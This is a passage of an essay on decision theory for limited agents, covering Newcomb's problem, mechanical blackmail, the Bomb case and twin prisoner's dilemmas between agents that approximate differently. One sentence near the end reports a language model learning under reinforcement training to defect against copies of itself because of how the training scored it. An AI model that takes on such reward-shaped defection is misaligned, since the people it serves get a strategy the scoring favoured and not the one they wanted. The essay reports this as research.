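Pragmatic FDT accepts that the advice changes as predictors become more sophisticated. At the bottom of the range is the predictor who goes only by nationality, which no choice of policy can alter, so the agent takes both boxes. Next comes a shrewd person with a good instinct for character. There is some connection here between the agent's reasoning and the forecast, but a weak one, and the recommendation is usually still to take both boxes and accept that the observer will probably foresee it. With a predictor who runs a real simulation, the match is obvious and the agent takes one box. (At the very top, an agent that can tell whether it is inside the simulation changes its policy once more.)

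The verdict that an agent should take both boxes when the predictor is a shrewd person is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic. If that person's guess follows the agent's actual conclusion with 60 per cent accuracy, taking one box is worth $600,000 on average and taking both is worth $401,000. Taking both makes sense only if the guess responds to something else, such as the agent's general manner, which would stay the same whatever the agent concluded. Randomised trials could help tell these two situations apart, but people will rarely have time to run them.

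Expected values make the abrupt change less troubling. An agent that gives the match a probability of just under one in a thousand takes both boxes, and one that gives it slightly more takes one box. But the two options are worth the same at that threshold, so an agent near it that chooses wrongly loses almost nothing. Many ordinary decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella, also change at a threshold. This doesn't fully answer MacAskill, who was asking about the physical facts rather than the agent's evidence. An agent that knew every detail of a half-sophisticated predictor would still have to decide whether its test for a match was satisfied. It could at least base that decision on whether the forecast changes when its own policy does.

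### A reward for the second-best choice

Pragmatic FDT also has a weakness that its author concedes. The agent avoids contradictions by keeping to a fixed method, with fixed standards for what counts as a likely match, and by following its suppositions only as far as that method requires. A predictor can target the method itself by rewarding the agent for choosing whatever its procedure ranks second. If the agent takes the reward into account, the second-ranked option moves to first and no longer earns the reward. If the agent ignores the reward, it takes its first choice and gets nothing.

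Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar problem for their own theory, a game that punishes anyone who acts as an FDT agent would. The FDT agent always loses this game, while agents following other theories may win. They call such problems unfair and claim only that FDT does at least as well as other theories on fair ones, where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on which theory it follows. They admit they have no precise definition of fairness. The predictor who rewards the second-best choice seems unfair, since it has to look at how the agent ranked its options as well as what it chose. A limited agent may still face such a problem if its procedure is public and somebody stands to gain by designing a problem around it.

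Pragmatic FDT also sets no limit on the search for matches, which could take any amount of time in a complicated world. To turn the method into a program, someone would have to decide where the agent looks first, how much testing is enough, and when it should stop. These choices matter little in Newcomb's problem. The million is a thousand times larger than the sum the agent gives up by taking one box, so the agent will take one box even if a hasty search leaves it only 1 per cent confident of a match.

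## A blackmail letter: how a small error of estimation reverses the choice

In Newcomb's problem, a limited agent can be very unsure whether the forecast depends on its own reasoning and still choose correctly. The problem that Yudkowsky and Soares call the mechanical blackmail involves the same two sums, a thousand dollars and a million, but leaves far less room for error.

A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both herself and the agent. She has written a program that, if run, will publish it and cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only the agent can stop it, by paying her $1,000 within 24 hours. She would like the money but doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving her letter. Her predictions are never wrong. The agent now has the letter. Should it pay?

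The program publishes automatically after a refusal, so the blackmailer cannot bluff. An ordinary blackmailer may well decide not to publish once she is refused, since publication hurts her too.

In an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, the agent is a wealthy artificial trader, and a researcher who has its source code threatens to set off a virus that would crash the market. The crash would cost each of them at least $150 million, and the trader can prevent it by wiring the researcher $100 million.

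### Who pays

A CDT agent reasons that the program is already running, so it will lose $1,000 if it pays and $1,000,000 if it refuses. An EDT agent takes the letter as given and compares the same two losses. Both agents pay, and both receive letters because the blackmailer can foresee that they will pay. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that either agent, if asked beforehand, would spend money to bind itself to refuse.

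The FDT agent sets the variable "my output on receiving the letter" to each option in turn. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer foresees payment, the letter arrives, and the agent loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", she foresees refusal and never starts the program, so the agent loses nothing. The agent therefore refuses. It uses the letter to identify which variable to set, just as it used the sight of a full box when both of Newcomb's boxes were transparent.

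If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, an agent that would refuse never receives a letter, so its refusal matters only as what it would do if one arrived. The problem is harder and more realistic when the blackmailer sometimes predicts wrongly.

### The threshold

Suppose that she starts the program against everyone who would pay and, by mistake, against a fraction p of those who would refuse. The expected losses are then:

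paying: $1,000

refusing: p × $1,000,000

Refusing is better than paying if p is below 0.1 per cent, and worse if p is above it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's first example, the error rate is 0.09 per cent and refusing costs $900 on average, so the FDT agent refuses, even after receiving a letter that the blackmailer sent by mistake. They then write that the agent pays if the error rate is "0.011%", but they must mean 0.11 per cent, at which refusing costs $1,100 on average. At 0.011 per cent, refusing would cost only $110, so the agent would refuse.

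The threshold is the sum demanded divided by the damage threatened. In Soares and Fallenstein's version it is 100/150, or two thirds, so the trader should refuse even if the researcher wrongly attacks half of those who refuse. Refusing a smaller demand requires a lower error rate. If the blackmailer asked for $10 instead of $1,000, the agent should pay unless her error rate were below one in 100,000.

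The threshold also falls if she overlooks some of the people who would pay. If she writes to only half of them, a policy of paying costs $500 on average, and refusing is better only if the chance that she writes to a refuser is below 0.05 per cent. In general, the agent should refuse only if she is more than a thousand times as likely to write to a payer as to a refuser.

An agent may also doubt whether the blackmailer predicts anything. Suppose it thinks there is a probability c that she starts the program against everybody, and that otherwise she predicts perfectly. Refusing then costs c × $1,000,000 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the agent should refuse only if it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that she is a real predictor. In Newcomb's problem, a probability of about one in a thousand that the forecast matched the agent's reasoning was enough to justify taking one box. The stakes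 are the same, but here the agent loses the million by relying on a dependence that doesn't exist, rather than by overlooking a real one as in Newcomb's problem. Pragmatic FDT, which falls back on the CDT choice when it finds no match, is therefore fairly safe here, because it pays $1,000 if its search fails.

If c is only 0.01 per cent, refusing is clearly the better policy, but an agent that updates on the letter can still end up paying. A true predictor would never have written to a refuser, so an agent that expected to refuse would conclude from the letter that this blackmailer writes to everyone, and would pay. A true predictor would foresee this and send the letter. An updateless agent avoids this by continuing to use the probability it had before the letter came.

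### Estimating the error rate

A real agent has to find out p in limited time. The following example is hypothetical and does not come from any of the works discussed here.

The blackmailer's true error rate is 0.05 per cent. An ideal FDT agent that knew this would refuse, and lose $500 on average. The limited agent doesn't know the rate, but it has an archive of records. Each record covers a different person whom the blackmailer could have ruined and who would have refused to pay. It shows whether she started the program. The agent reads as many records as it has time for, and pays if the error rate in those records exceeds 0.1 per cent.

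If it reads 1,000 records, it will find half an error on average. One error in 1,000 is exactly 0.1 per cent, so the agent refuses if it finds none or one, and pays if it finds two or more. For rare, independent events such as these, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of finding k errors when the average is m:

e<sup>−m</sup> × m<sup>k</sup> / k!

With m = 0.5, the agent finds no errors with probability 0.607 and one error with probability 0.303, so it has about a 9 per cent chance of finding two or more and wrongly paying. With 10,000 records, the average is five errors and the agent pays only if it finds at least eleven, which happens about 1.4 per cent of the time.

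| Records read | Errors that make the agent pay | Chance of wrongly paying |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 1 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 11 | 1.4% |

The first row shows that a small change to such a procedure can have a large effect. An agent that stops one record earlier is more than four times as likely to pay, because one error in 999 records is just over 0.1 per cent.

The extra reading is worthwhile only if it costs less than it saves. An agent that pays by mistake loses $1,000, when refusing would have cost it $500 on average. Reading 10,000 records instead of 1,000 reduces the average loss from such mistakes from about $45 to about $7, so the extra 9,000 records are worth about $38 to the agent, or less than half a cent each. A busy agent may do better without them.

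The agent can also err in the other direction. If the true rate is 0.2 per cent, it should pay, but with 1,000 records there is about a 41 per cent chance that it will find at most one error and refuse. With 10,000 records, the chance that it wrongly refuses is only about 1 per cent.

The agent's estimate also depends on whom the records cover. Police files, for example, would list people who received letters and leave out the refusers whom the blackmailer correctly left alone. If 99 people in 100 would refuse, nearly 5 per cent of her letters go to refusers, even though she wrongly writes to only 0.05 per cent of them. An agent that mistook the share of letters sent to refusers for the share of refusers who receive letters would pay, however many files it read.

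### What the blackmailer gains by knowing the sample

The blackmailer gains $1,000 if the agent pays and loses $1,000,000 if it refuses, so she should start the program only if she is more than 99.9 per cent sure of payment. If she knows only that the agent reads 1,000 records at random, she can work out that it has a 9 per cent chance of paying, so she should not start the program.

The blackmailer can work out from the number of records how much evidence she would need to plant. Two errors among the records the agent reads will make it pay, whereas an agent that reads 10,000 records would have to find eleven. Forging errors may be cheap, but each real one costs her $1,000,000, because she loses that much herself whenever she starts the program against someone who refuses to pay. She would have to collect from 2,000 later victims to recover the cost of two real errors.

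She gains much more if she knows which records the agent will read, and she doesn't need to tamper with anything. She reads the same records, does the same division, and learns whether the agent will pay. Suppose a thousand agents each read a different set of 1,000 records. About 90 of them will find two or more errors, and she can write to those 90 and collect $90,000 without risk. If each agent read 10,000 records, she would collect about $14,000. Under the ideal rule, all of her victims would have refused.

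If she can also choose the order of the records, she can do this to almost anyone. An archive of 20,000 records with an error rate of 0.05 per cent contains about ten errors, and she only has to move two of them into the first 1,000. Every record is still genuine and the overall rate hasn't changed, but any agent that starts at the beginning and stops after 1,000 records will pay.

The agent's best defence may be to make its sample unpredictable. If it picks its 1,000 records at random after the letter arrives, and the blackmailer can't foresee the selection, her chance of being paid returns to 9 per cent and she has no reason to write. This protects the agent better than reading 10,000 records that she can also read. Alternatively, the agent could fix its choice before she makes her forecast, but it would then have to refuse even if the records later showed an error rate of 1 per cent. If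 the blackmailer also tries to fix her choice first, they are in a commitment race.

### When the mistake has already happened

All these calculations compare policies as they look before any letter arrives. FDT's critics ask about an agent that has already received a letter by mistake, and doing well on average in other cases does not help that agent.

In the Bomb case from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the FDT agent is in the same position, because the predictor has wrongly predicted that the agent would take Right and has put the bomb in Left. A policy of taking Left means death once in a trillion trillion cases, while taking Right always costs $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless death is worse than losing $100 trillion trillion. MacAskill also removes the usual practical reasons for sticking to a policy by making the agent the last person in the universe, who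 will never face another prediction. He accuses FDT of violating a requirement he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which is to take the better option when every outcome is certain.

Schwarz's objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* is closer to the mechanical blackmail. You have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if made public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. One reply is that people who refuse seldom receive such demands, but he thinks this is beside the point because you have already received one. He adds that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and that you know you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone.

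The threshold explains part of this intuition. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a demand for $1 lowers the threshold to one in a million, and an FDT agent will also pay unless the blackmailer's error rate is below that. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is that low, the agent would need about three million records without an error. Nobody has such evidence in real life, so FDT and common sense would agree on paying. But Schwarz can stipulate that the blackmailer is accurate enough, and then FDT and common sense disagree.

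A commenter on MacAskill's post makes a similar complaint about Bomb, that people judge badly when a dreadful outcome has a tiny probability. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. Left is then the better policy as long as the predictor errs less than one time in ten, and an unlucky agent that sticks to it loses $900 more than it had to, which is much easier to accept. However, Bentham's Bulldog has a case that doesn't rely on tiny probabilities. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor that is right 99.9 per cent of the time wakes you only if it forecasts that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. Being awake is very good for you, so the policy of cutting off the leg is clearly worth having. Thirty years later you are awake whatever you do, but an FDT agent still cuts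 off its leg.

### Judging the case or the policy

Defenders of FDT reply that one should judge a policy over all the cases it covers. In the comments on MacAskill's post, Demski compares the agent in Bomb to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational. Another commenter, who works at MIRI, compares MacAskill's argument to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

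These comparisons leave out the difficulty in Bomb, which is that the agent in front of the boxes can still take Right, just as the blackmail victim can still pay. The gambler has nothing left to decide once the dice have landed, and the passengers can't get off the plane.

The same MIRI commenter gives a better example, in which you still have a choice to make. A good predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin in which you win $2 if you call it correctly and lose $1 if you don't. The predictor will pay you only if it forecasts that you would have paid after losing. If you lose, the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs implies that you should keep your dollar, since paying gains you nothing. But someone who would keep the dollar can never collect when they win, so they miss a bet worth 50 cents on average. A person who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs must therefore give up many profitable agreements,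 including the hitchhiker's ride out of the desert. MacAskill can accept this and still say that paying is irrational, even though it is useful to be someone who pays.

Some defenders reply instead that the agent reading the note might itself be the predictor's simulation. Another comment on the post shows that this reply depends on what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, its choice didn't depend on how the agent responds to a bomb, and an updateless agent that sees a bomb can take Right. If the simulation saw a bomb too, the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation or the real agent, and choosing Left might save the real agent $100. But an agent that cares only about itself, and not about its copies, would still take Right, because it loses nothing by doing so if it is a simulation and avoids burning if it is real. Bentham's Bulldog adds that if we stipulate that the simulation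 isn't conscious, a conscious reader knows that it is real.

### Bomb as a ransomware attack

Bomb seems less strange if the predictor has a motive, such as losing something whenever an agent takes Left and finds a bomb. The predictor is then like an extortionist who can encrypt a company's files and demand $100 to restore them. Attacking a company that refuses to pay wastes effort and attracts the police, so the extortionist attacks only companies that it expects to pay. A company known to refuse loses its files only when the extortionist misjudges it, which happens once in a trillion trillion times. The company accepts that risk because its policy otherwise keeps attackers away. Similarly, a player in an ordinary game who turns down insulting offers will occasionally go home with nothing, but other people make them better offers.

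This explains why anyone would want the policy, but it doesn't settle what the company should do once the extortionist has encrypted its files. Game theorists have their own version of that dispute. Demski notes that one can draw Bomb as a single-player game tree. Taking Left is part of the strategy with the highest expected value at the start of the tree. Taking Right follows if each move must also be the best one from the point where the player makes it. CDT agents meet that further requirement and FDT agents don't, so the disagreement remains when the problem is translated into game theory.

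### Keeping a commitment

Both sides agree that an agent should bind itself to refuse if it can do so before the blackmailer makes her forecast and her error rate is below the threshold. Some of FDT's defenders now build on this and suggest understanding the theory as advice about commitments, on which an agent should resolve, once and for all, to do whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to do. When the letter comes, the agent refuses because it made that resolution, much as people get up early because they decided to the night before. Defenders then don't have to claim that refusing changes the past, or even that refusing is rational when considered by itself. The resulting advice is the same as before, so an agent that follows it in Bomb still burns.

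In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz is willing to suppose that a perfectly rational agent could bind itself in this way. But he argues that such an agent no longer decides anything when the time comes, because it has turned its later self into an automaton that carries out a plan. So a rational agent might take one box, or by the same reasoning refuse a blackmailer, without having rationally decided to.

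Schwarz also doubts that people benefit from committing in advance to one-boxing in problems they may never meet. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1 million in the opaque box only for people who would take *both* boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new problem, but those who would one-box in the original leave with $1,000 and the others with $1,001,000. Schwarz says we can't tell which disposition is better unless we know which demon is more common. A reader replied beneath the post that people constantly reward others for being trustworthy, whereas vengeful demons are rare. That seems right, but the case for committing in advance then depends on how often each kind of situation occurs, which a limited agent again has to estimate.

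Critics of FDT have proposed other ways to get the benefits of refusing blackmail. MacAskill would apply CDT separately to acts and to characters. The best character to have is one that refuses blackmail, but the best act once the letter has come is to pay. Schwarz suggests in his review that a designer could build a vengeful CDT agent that would rather bring the blackmailer down with it than give in. In the mechanical blackmail case, it would have to value its pride at more than $999,000. Such an agent needs little computation because it doesn't have to estimate anything. For the same reason, it refuses whether the error rate is 0.09, 0.11 or 5 per cent, while an FDT agent that knew the rate would start paying above 0.1 per cent.

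### What more computation would settle

An agent with unlimited computation would read the whole archive, so moving two errors to the front would have no effect. It would also find every dependence between the blackmailer's forecast and its own procedure that could be inferred from the available evidence. But it could still misjudge her error rate for lack of evidence. If only 1,000 records exist, it has the same 9 per cent chance of finding two errors and wrongly paying.

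Suppose, finally, that the unlimited agent knows the error rate is exactly 0.09 per cent and has received a letter. It knows that a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, that a policy of paying costs $1,000, and that refusing now will cost it $1,000,000. Schwarz and Yudkowsky could agree on all these figures and still disagree about whether the agent should pay, because they disagree about whether it should compare the average costs of the two policies or the costs of paying and refusing now.

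## The twin prisoner's dilemma when the twins approximate differently

The blackmailer has to study the agent in order to profit from it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma nobody studies anybody. Two agents who reason in the same way face the same choice in separate rooms, with no means of communicating. Each can cooperate or defect, and Yudkowsky and Soares give these payoffs:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
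|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

A CDT agent defects because it reasons that its act has no effect on its twin and that defecting earns an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. The twin reasons the same way, so each gets $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates because its cooperating would be evidence that its twin cooperates too. An FDT agent also cooperates. It asks what the reasoning that both twins follow should conclude. If the conclusion is "cooperate", both get $1,000,000, and if it is "defect", both get $1,000.

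The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that this is a form of Newcomb's problem. The twin's cooperation is worth a million dollars to the agent, like a full box B, and defecting adds $1,000, like box A. The twins in the example are perfect psychological twins, and in *Cheating Death in Damascus* they also share the same state of knowledge. FDT's equation relies on this because the variable that the agent sets, FDT(P, G, x), includes the agent's beliefs, graph and observations as well as its procedure. Exact copies in identical rooms therefore share that variable, but two people who have both adopted FDT don't if they have lived different lives and hold different beliefs.

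### One node or two

*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues from this that real FDT agents would defect against each other. The post is mainly about updateless decision theory, but its author means the argument to cover FDT as well.

Each node in an FDT agent's graph stands for a variable. In this argument, the node for a decision procedure represents a table, perhaps an infinite one, that lists a choice for every situation. Procedures with different tables therefore have different nodes.

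No real agent can run the ideal procedure. A real agent might estimate expected utilities from a random sample of scenarios, use rough probabilities, or apply rules of thumb to planning problems that are too hard to solve. Another agent approximating the same procedure will probably take other shortcuts. Suppose one agent samples 1,000 scenarios before each choice and the other samples 2,000. They will make the same choice in nearly every problem, but their tables will differ somewhere, so the graph needs a node for each.

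The author also draws a node for the ideal procedure, with an arrow to each approximation. Each agent tries to do what the ideal recommends, and succeeds with a probability that depends on its computation budget. Once we know what the ideal recommends, knowing about one agent's mistakes doesn't help us predict the other's. The author admits having no great argument for these arrows, but finds it natural to think of an approximation as the ideal plus noise.

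The agent sets its own node to "cooperate" and then to "defect", and works out what follows in each case. No arrow leads from the agent's approximation to the other agent's, or back up to the ideal. The other agent therefore has the same probability of cooperating in both hypotheticals, and defecting earns $1,000 more. A CDT agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem by the same reasoning. The other agent also reasons this way, so both defect and each gets $1,000.

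The author compares this with a way of getting CDT agents to cooperate. A CDT agent that regarded every exact physical duplicate of itself as itself could cooperate with a duplicate, but painting one of their rooms a different colour would make them two agents and end the cooperation. FDT agents are somewhat better off because the same algorithm can run on different hardware. But an FDT agent still influences its twin's choice only by being identical to the twin in the relevant respect.

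An exception may arise when one agent builds its approximation by copying the other's and adding noise. An arrow then leads from the original to the copy, and the author thinks mutual cooperation is arguably possible. But the arrow runs only one way, so the copy still finds that its choice doesn't affect the original.

### Conditioning on the output

To fix this, the author replaces the logical counterfactual with an ordinary conditional probability. The agent now asks what it should expect on learning that its procedure outputs "cooperate", instead of setting its node. That output is evidence about what the ideal recommends, which is evidence about the other agent.

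The post gives no figures, but some hypothetical ones show how much this changes. Suppose each agent does what the ideal recommends 90 per cent of the time, and neither has any idea beforehand whether the ideal says "cooperate" or "defect". The two agents choose alike if both follow the ideal or both miss it, which has a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. An agent that conditions on its output then expects:

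cooperating: 0.82 × $1,000,000 = $820,000

defecting: 0.18 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $181,000

An agent that sets its node instead assigns the other agent a 50 per cent chance of cooperating, whichever action it considers for itself. It expects $500,000 from cooperating and $501,000 from defecting, so it defects. The agent that conditions on its node would still cooperate if each agent followed the ideal only 52 per cent of the time.

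This cooperation can break down when an agent is certain that the ideal says "cooperate". The agent then learns nothing more about the other agent from its own output, unless their mistakes are also correlated. The other agent will cooperate with probability 0.9 regardless, so defecting is again worth $1,000 more. The author allows for this by requiring that nothing "screens off" one output from the other. In the example, the agent cooperates as long as it is less than about 99.986 per cent sure of what the ideal recommends. An agent facing a hard problem could easily be less sure than that, but everybody who has read about the twin dilemma knows what FDT is supposed to recommend there.

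Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT in a note. They didn't adopt it because nobody has defined conditional probabilities that work when the supposed output is false. They also object to conditioning in general, and illustrate the objection with a choice between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what it would have done, and the agent then needs a $1,000 check-up. An EDT agent that believes it almost always takes the $1 will regard taking the $100 as a sign that a cosmic ray has hit it, so it takes the $1. Conditioning on the procedure's output avoids this particular mistake, since a cosmic ray changes the act but not the output.

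It doesn't avoid every such mistake. The post's author acknowledges a problem called Troll Bridge, a logical relative of the smoking lesion, in which people usually think that the version with counterfactuals gives the right answer and the version with conditionals doesn't. The author is less worried about the smoking lesion itself, because an agent that feels the urge to smoke already knows whatever it could learn about the lesion from its choice, and may as well smoke. If the agent can't notice the urge, the author doubts that it is really making a choice.

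Conditioning doesn't guarantee cooperation between weak agents either. Working out every correlation takes a lot of computation, and an agent that can't do much may consider only what its act would cause, which is usually a good enough guide. It then defects as a CDT agent would, even though it is trying to follow the evidential version.

### Ways to restore the match

FDT agents might follow the ideal exactly on easy problems, including the twin dilemma, and approximate it only on hard ones. Both twins would then run the same procedure in the dilemma. The author finds this fairly realistic for idealised puzzles, but objects that the agents would have to agree exactly on which problems are easy, and be confident that they agreed. An agent with more computation available can follow the ideal in more situations, so it would count more problems as easy. Important real-life situations are also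 so messy that hardly any agent would follow the ideal exactly in them.

The demand for identical lines seems too strict. It arises from letting a node stand for a whole table. In FDT's equation, the variable stands for the output on one set of inputs, so a disagreement over some other problem wouldn't matter. But those inputs include the agent's beliefs and its graph, so two agents who have learned different things about the world would still have different variables.

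Agents might also converge on a standard way of approximating, just as people meeting in a strange city without an agreed place might all go to the main station. The author accepts that this could happen but thinks it helps the conditional version more than the counterfactual one. Any convergence helps the conditional version because it raises the correlation between the agents, while the counterfactual version gains only if they converge on exactly the same procedure. An agent with more computing power would also have to give up some accuracy to match a weaker one. It might accept this if it chose its policy as though it didn't yet know which of the two it would be, but it would then have to leave part of its computing budget unused.

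A third suggestion is that the agent should choose as if it were setting the ideal's node, which has an arrow to the other agent. It can do this because, although it doesn't know most of what the ideal recommends, it knows that other agents' approximations derive from the ideal. If the other agent follows the ideal 90 per cent of the time, cooperating appears to be worth $900,000 and defecting $101,000. Two agents that reasoned this way would cooperate.

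The author is doubtful, because an agent that isn't really setting the ideal's node is acting on an influence it doesn't have, and it is unclear why it shouldn't defect. An opponent who doesn't pretend will defect against it. If both pretend and both know it, the author argues, each will think the other mistakenly believes that two ideal agents are playing and will therefore cooperate, so each will defect. This last step is less convincing than the rest, because two agents who had thought that far might be expected to notice that the other is reasoning in the same way and is about to defect too.

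### Exact twins in different roles

Even perfect copies can have separate nodes if they learn different things. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* describes a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its clone in which one is randomly made the guard and the other the inmate. Each is told only its own role. If both cooperate, the guard gets 4 and the inmate 3. If both defect, the guard gets 0 and the inmate −1. Either can gain 2 by defecting while the other cooperates.

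Each twin's role determines which variable it sets. The guard sets "my output on learning that I am the guard", and the inmate sets "my output on learning that I am the inmate". A function can give different outputs for these two inputs, so neither variable depends on the other. Both twins defect and get an average payoff of −0.5, instead of the 3.5 they would have got by cooperating.

A commenter pointed out that choosing policies solves this, and the author agreed. The agent sets a single node for the whole policy, "cooperate as guard and cooperate as inmate", which both clones carry out. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer this version of FDT. It works here because the clones share one policy and only apply it to different situations. Two agents that approximate FDT differently have different policies, and choosing a whole policy at once doesn't make them the same.

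### Approximating from the bottom up

All this assumes that agents approximate from the top down, starting with the ideal theory and making concessions to their limits. An agent could also approximate from the bottom up, starting with a few simple principles of choice and improving them as it gains experience and computing power, perhaps coming closer to some ideal. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* suggests that this may be the more plausible picture for AI systems. Two developers might each choose some initial principles and release systems that later grow more capable and meet. The systems might have little in common by then, in which case even the conditional version might not lead them to cooperate.

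Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer develop such a theory in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces a sequence of decision problems. For each one, it chooses an option, estimates the reward, and then learns the actual reward. It also has a set of hypotheses, such as all the programs that run within a certain time. Each hypothesis gives a recommended option and a promised reward for taking it.

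The theory has two requirements for the agent. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent estimates, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total amount by which rewards in those tests fall short of the predictions grows without limit.

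An agent can meet both demands by holding an auction before each choice. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its current wealth. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and collects the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much soon runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, which eventually pays for another test. The procedure takes only slightly more computation than the hypotheses themselves. The theory guarantees good behaviour only in the long run and does not determine what the agent should do in a single decision.

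For example, suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a fixed payment and a bet that pays 1 if a particular binary digit of π is 1. Each digit is too far along in the expansion for the agent to calculate in time. If no method within its computational limits predicts the digits better than chance, the agent learns to bet when the payment is below 1/2 and to take the payment when it is above 1/2.

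The agent needs no logical counterfactuals, because it never considers what reward it would have received from an option it didn't take. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if some option reliably gives at least a certain reward, and the agent can identify that option with little computation, it will learn to get at least that reward on average. The agent therefore learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem and to cooperate with an exact copy of itself. The copy cooperates whenever the agent does, so a hypothesis that recommends cooperating and predicts the reward for mutual cooperation is correct every time the agent follows it.

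When two different learners of this kind play each other, cooperation is possible but not certain. Game theorists often give the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player, so a player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves, there are two learners whose play settles as close to that pattern as one likes. These patterns include mutual cooperation, but also some that are barely better for both players than mutual defection. The learners consider only the reward in the current round, so they don't cooperate for fear of later punishment, as players in repeated games often do.

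The two demands imply that, for such cooperation to last, each agent must keep testing the hypothesis "defect, and get slightly more than 3" and keep rejecting it. If the other player cooperates during a test, the agent gets 5 and the hypothesis gains credit. If the other player also defects, the agent gets 1 and the hypothesis loses about as much credit. The agent can therefore keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the other player defects in roughly half of the tests or more. Identical learners would meet this condition automatically because they would run their tests in the same rounds. Learners that developed separately would need some other reason for their tests to coincide.

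Other methods of learning can lead away from cooperation even between copies. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that the language model Kimi K2.6 learned to defect when trained on twin dilemmas, because the training scored each answer against a group of the model's other answers, and defectors never do worse than average in such a group.

### How likely an exact match has to be

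A top-down FDT agent could defend cooperation by allowing for the chance that the other agent runs exactly the same approximation. The 2022 post accepts this in principle but argues that the chance is far too small. There are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a decision theory, and the slightest difference between two approximations makes them separate nodes.

How small is too small depends on the payoffs. Suppose the other agent runs exactly the same procedure with probability r, and otherwise chooses independently and cooperates with probability c. The general equation in *Cheating Death in Damascus* already allows for this kind of uncertainty, since it averages over the graphs that the agent thinks possible. With the payoffs from the start of this section, the agent expects:

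cooperating: r × $1,000,000 + (1 − r) × c × $1,000,000

defecting: r × $1,000 + (1 − r) × (c × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

The first sum exceeds the second by r × $1,000,000 − $1,000, whatever c is, so cooperating is better if r is above 0.1 per cent. If the independent agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect, the two agents make the same choice with probability r + (1 − r)/2, which is 50.05 per cent when r is 0.1 per cent. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is better if the predictor's accuracy is above the same 50.05 per cent.

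These payoffs are unusually favourable to cooperation, because the agent risks $1,000 to gain $1,000,000. Suppose the payoffs are instead 3, 1, 5 and 0. If the agents match with probability m, cooperating is worth 3m and defecting is worth m + 5(1 − m), so cooperating is better only if m exceeds 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If an agent that isn't running the same procedure chooses at random, r must be above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. The required r now also depends on c, and is 1/3 if the independent agent always defects and 1/2 if it always cooperates.

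The matching rate is how often one agent would match the other's choice, whichever choice the other made. An agent can't find this rate just by counting how often the two have agreed. Two agents who always defect for unrelated reasons agree every time, but if one switched to cooperating, the other would still defect.

The number of possible approximations doesn't determine how large r is, because agents don't pick their procedures at random and may have got them from the same source. Two installations of one program will almost certainly run the same procedure, although they may have seen different data. If two agents' designers worked separately, an exact match in procedure, beliefs and graph could easily be less likely than one in a thousand, in which case the author's conclusion holds even with a million dollars at stake.

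### When a close approximation is enough

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares have their FDT agent cooperate because its twin runs "(a close approximation of)" its algorithm. The 2022 post quotes this phrase and reports finding no explanation of why a close approximation would be enough. Levinstein and Soares do say that if a predictor runs a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent, the two outputs should still vary together in the agent's hypotheticals. They admit that this requires a theory of when different algorithms are similar enough, and that nobody has a complete one.

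A commenter on the post thinks its author takes the rules for logical nodes too seriously. In the commenter's view, people construct these nodes to get a good practical account of what happens when they make decisions, and agents who care about different things may draw them differently. An agent can therefore draw one node for the reasoning that two similar approximations share, instead of giving them separate nodes, and let each twin's choice follow that node most of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares model Newcomb's predictor this way, with a forecast that follows the agent's output 99 per cent of the time.

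The commenter seems right that the graph is the agent's own model and that the agent may simplify it. But an agent that can draw nodes however it likes could also draw an arrow from its reasoning to the smoking lesion, so it needs some way to tell good simplifications from bad ones. Pragmatic FDT suggests one, since its test for a match doesn't require two procedures to agree on every input. For the agents that sample 1,000 and 2,000 scenarios, one could vary the dilemma's payoffs many times and check whether a change that makes one agent switch to defecting usually makes the other switch too. The lesion would fail such a test, but if the two agents pass it, a single node with a little noise will predict their behaviour in this kind of problem better than two unconnected nodes.

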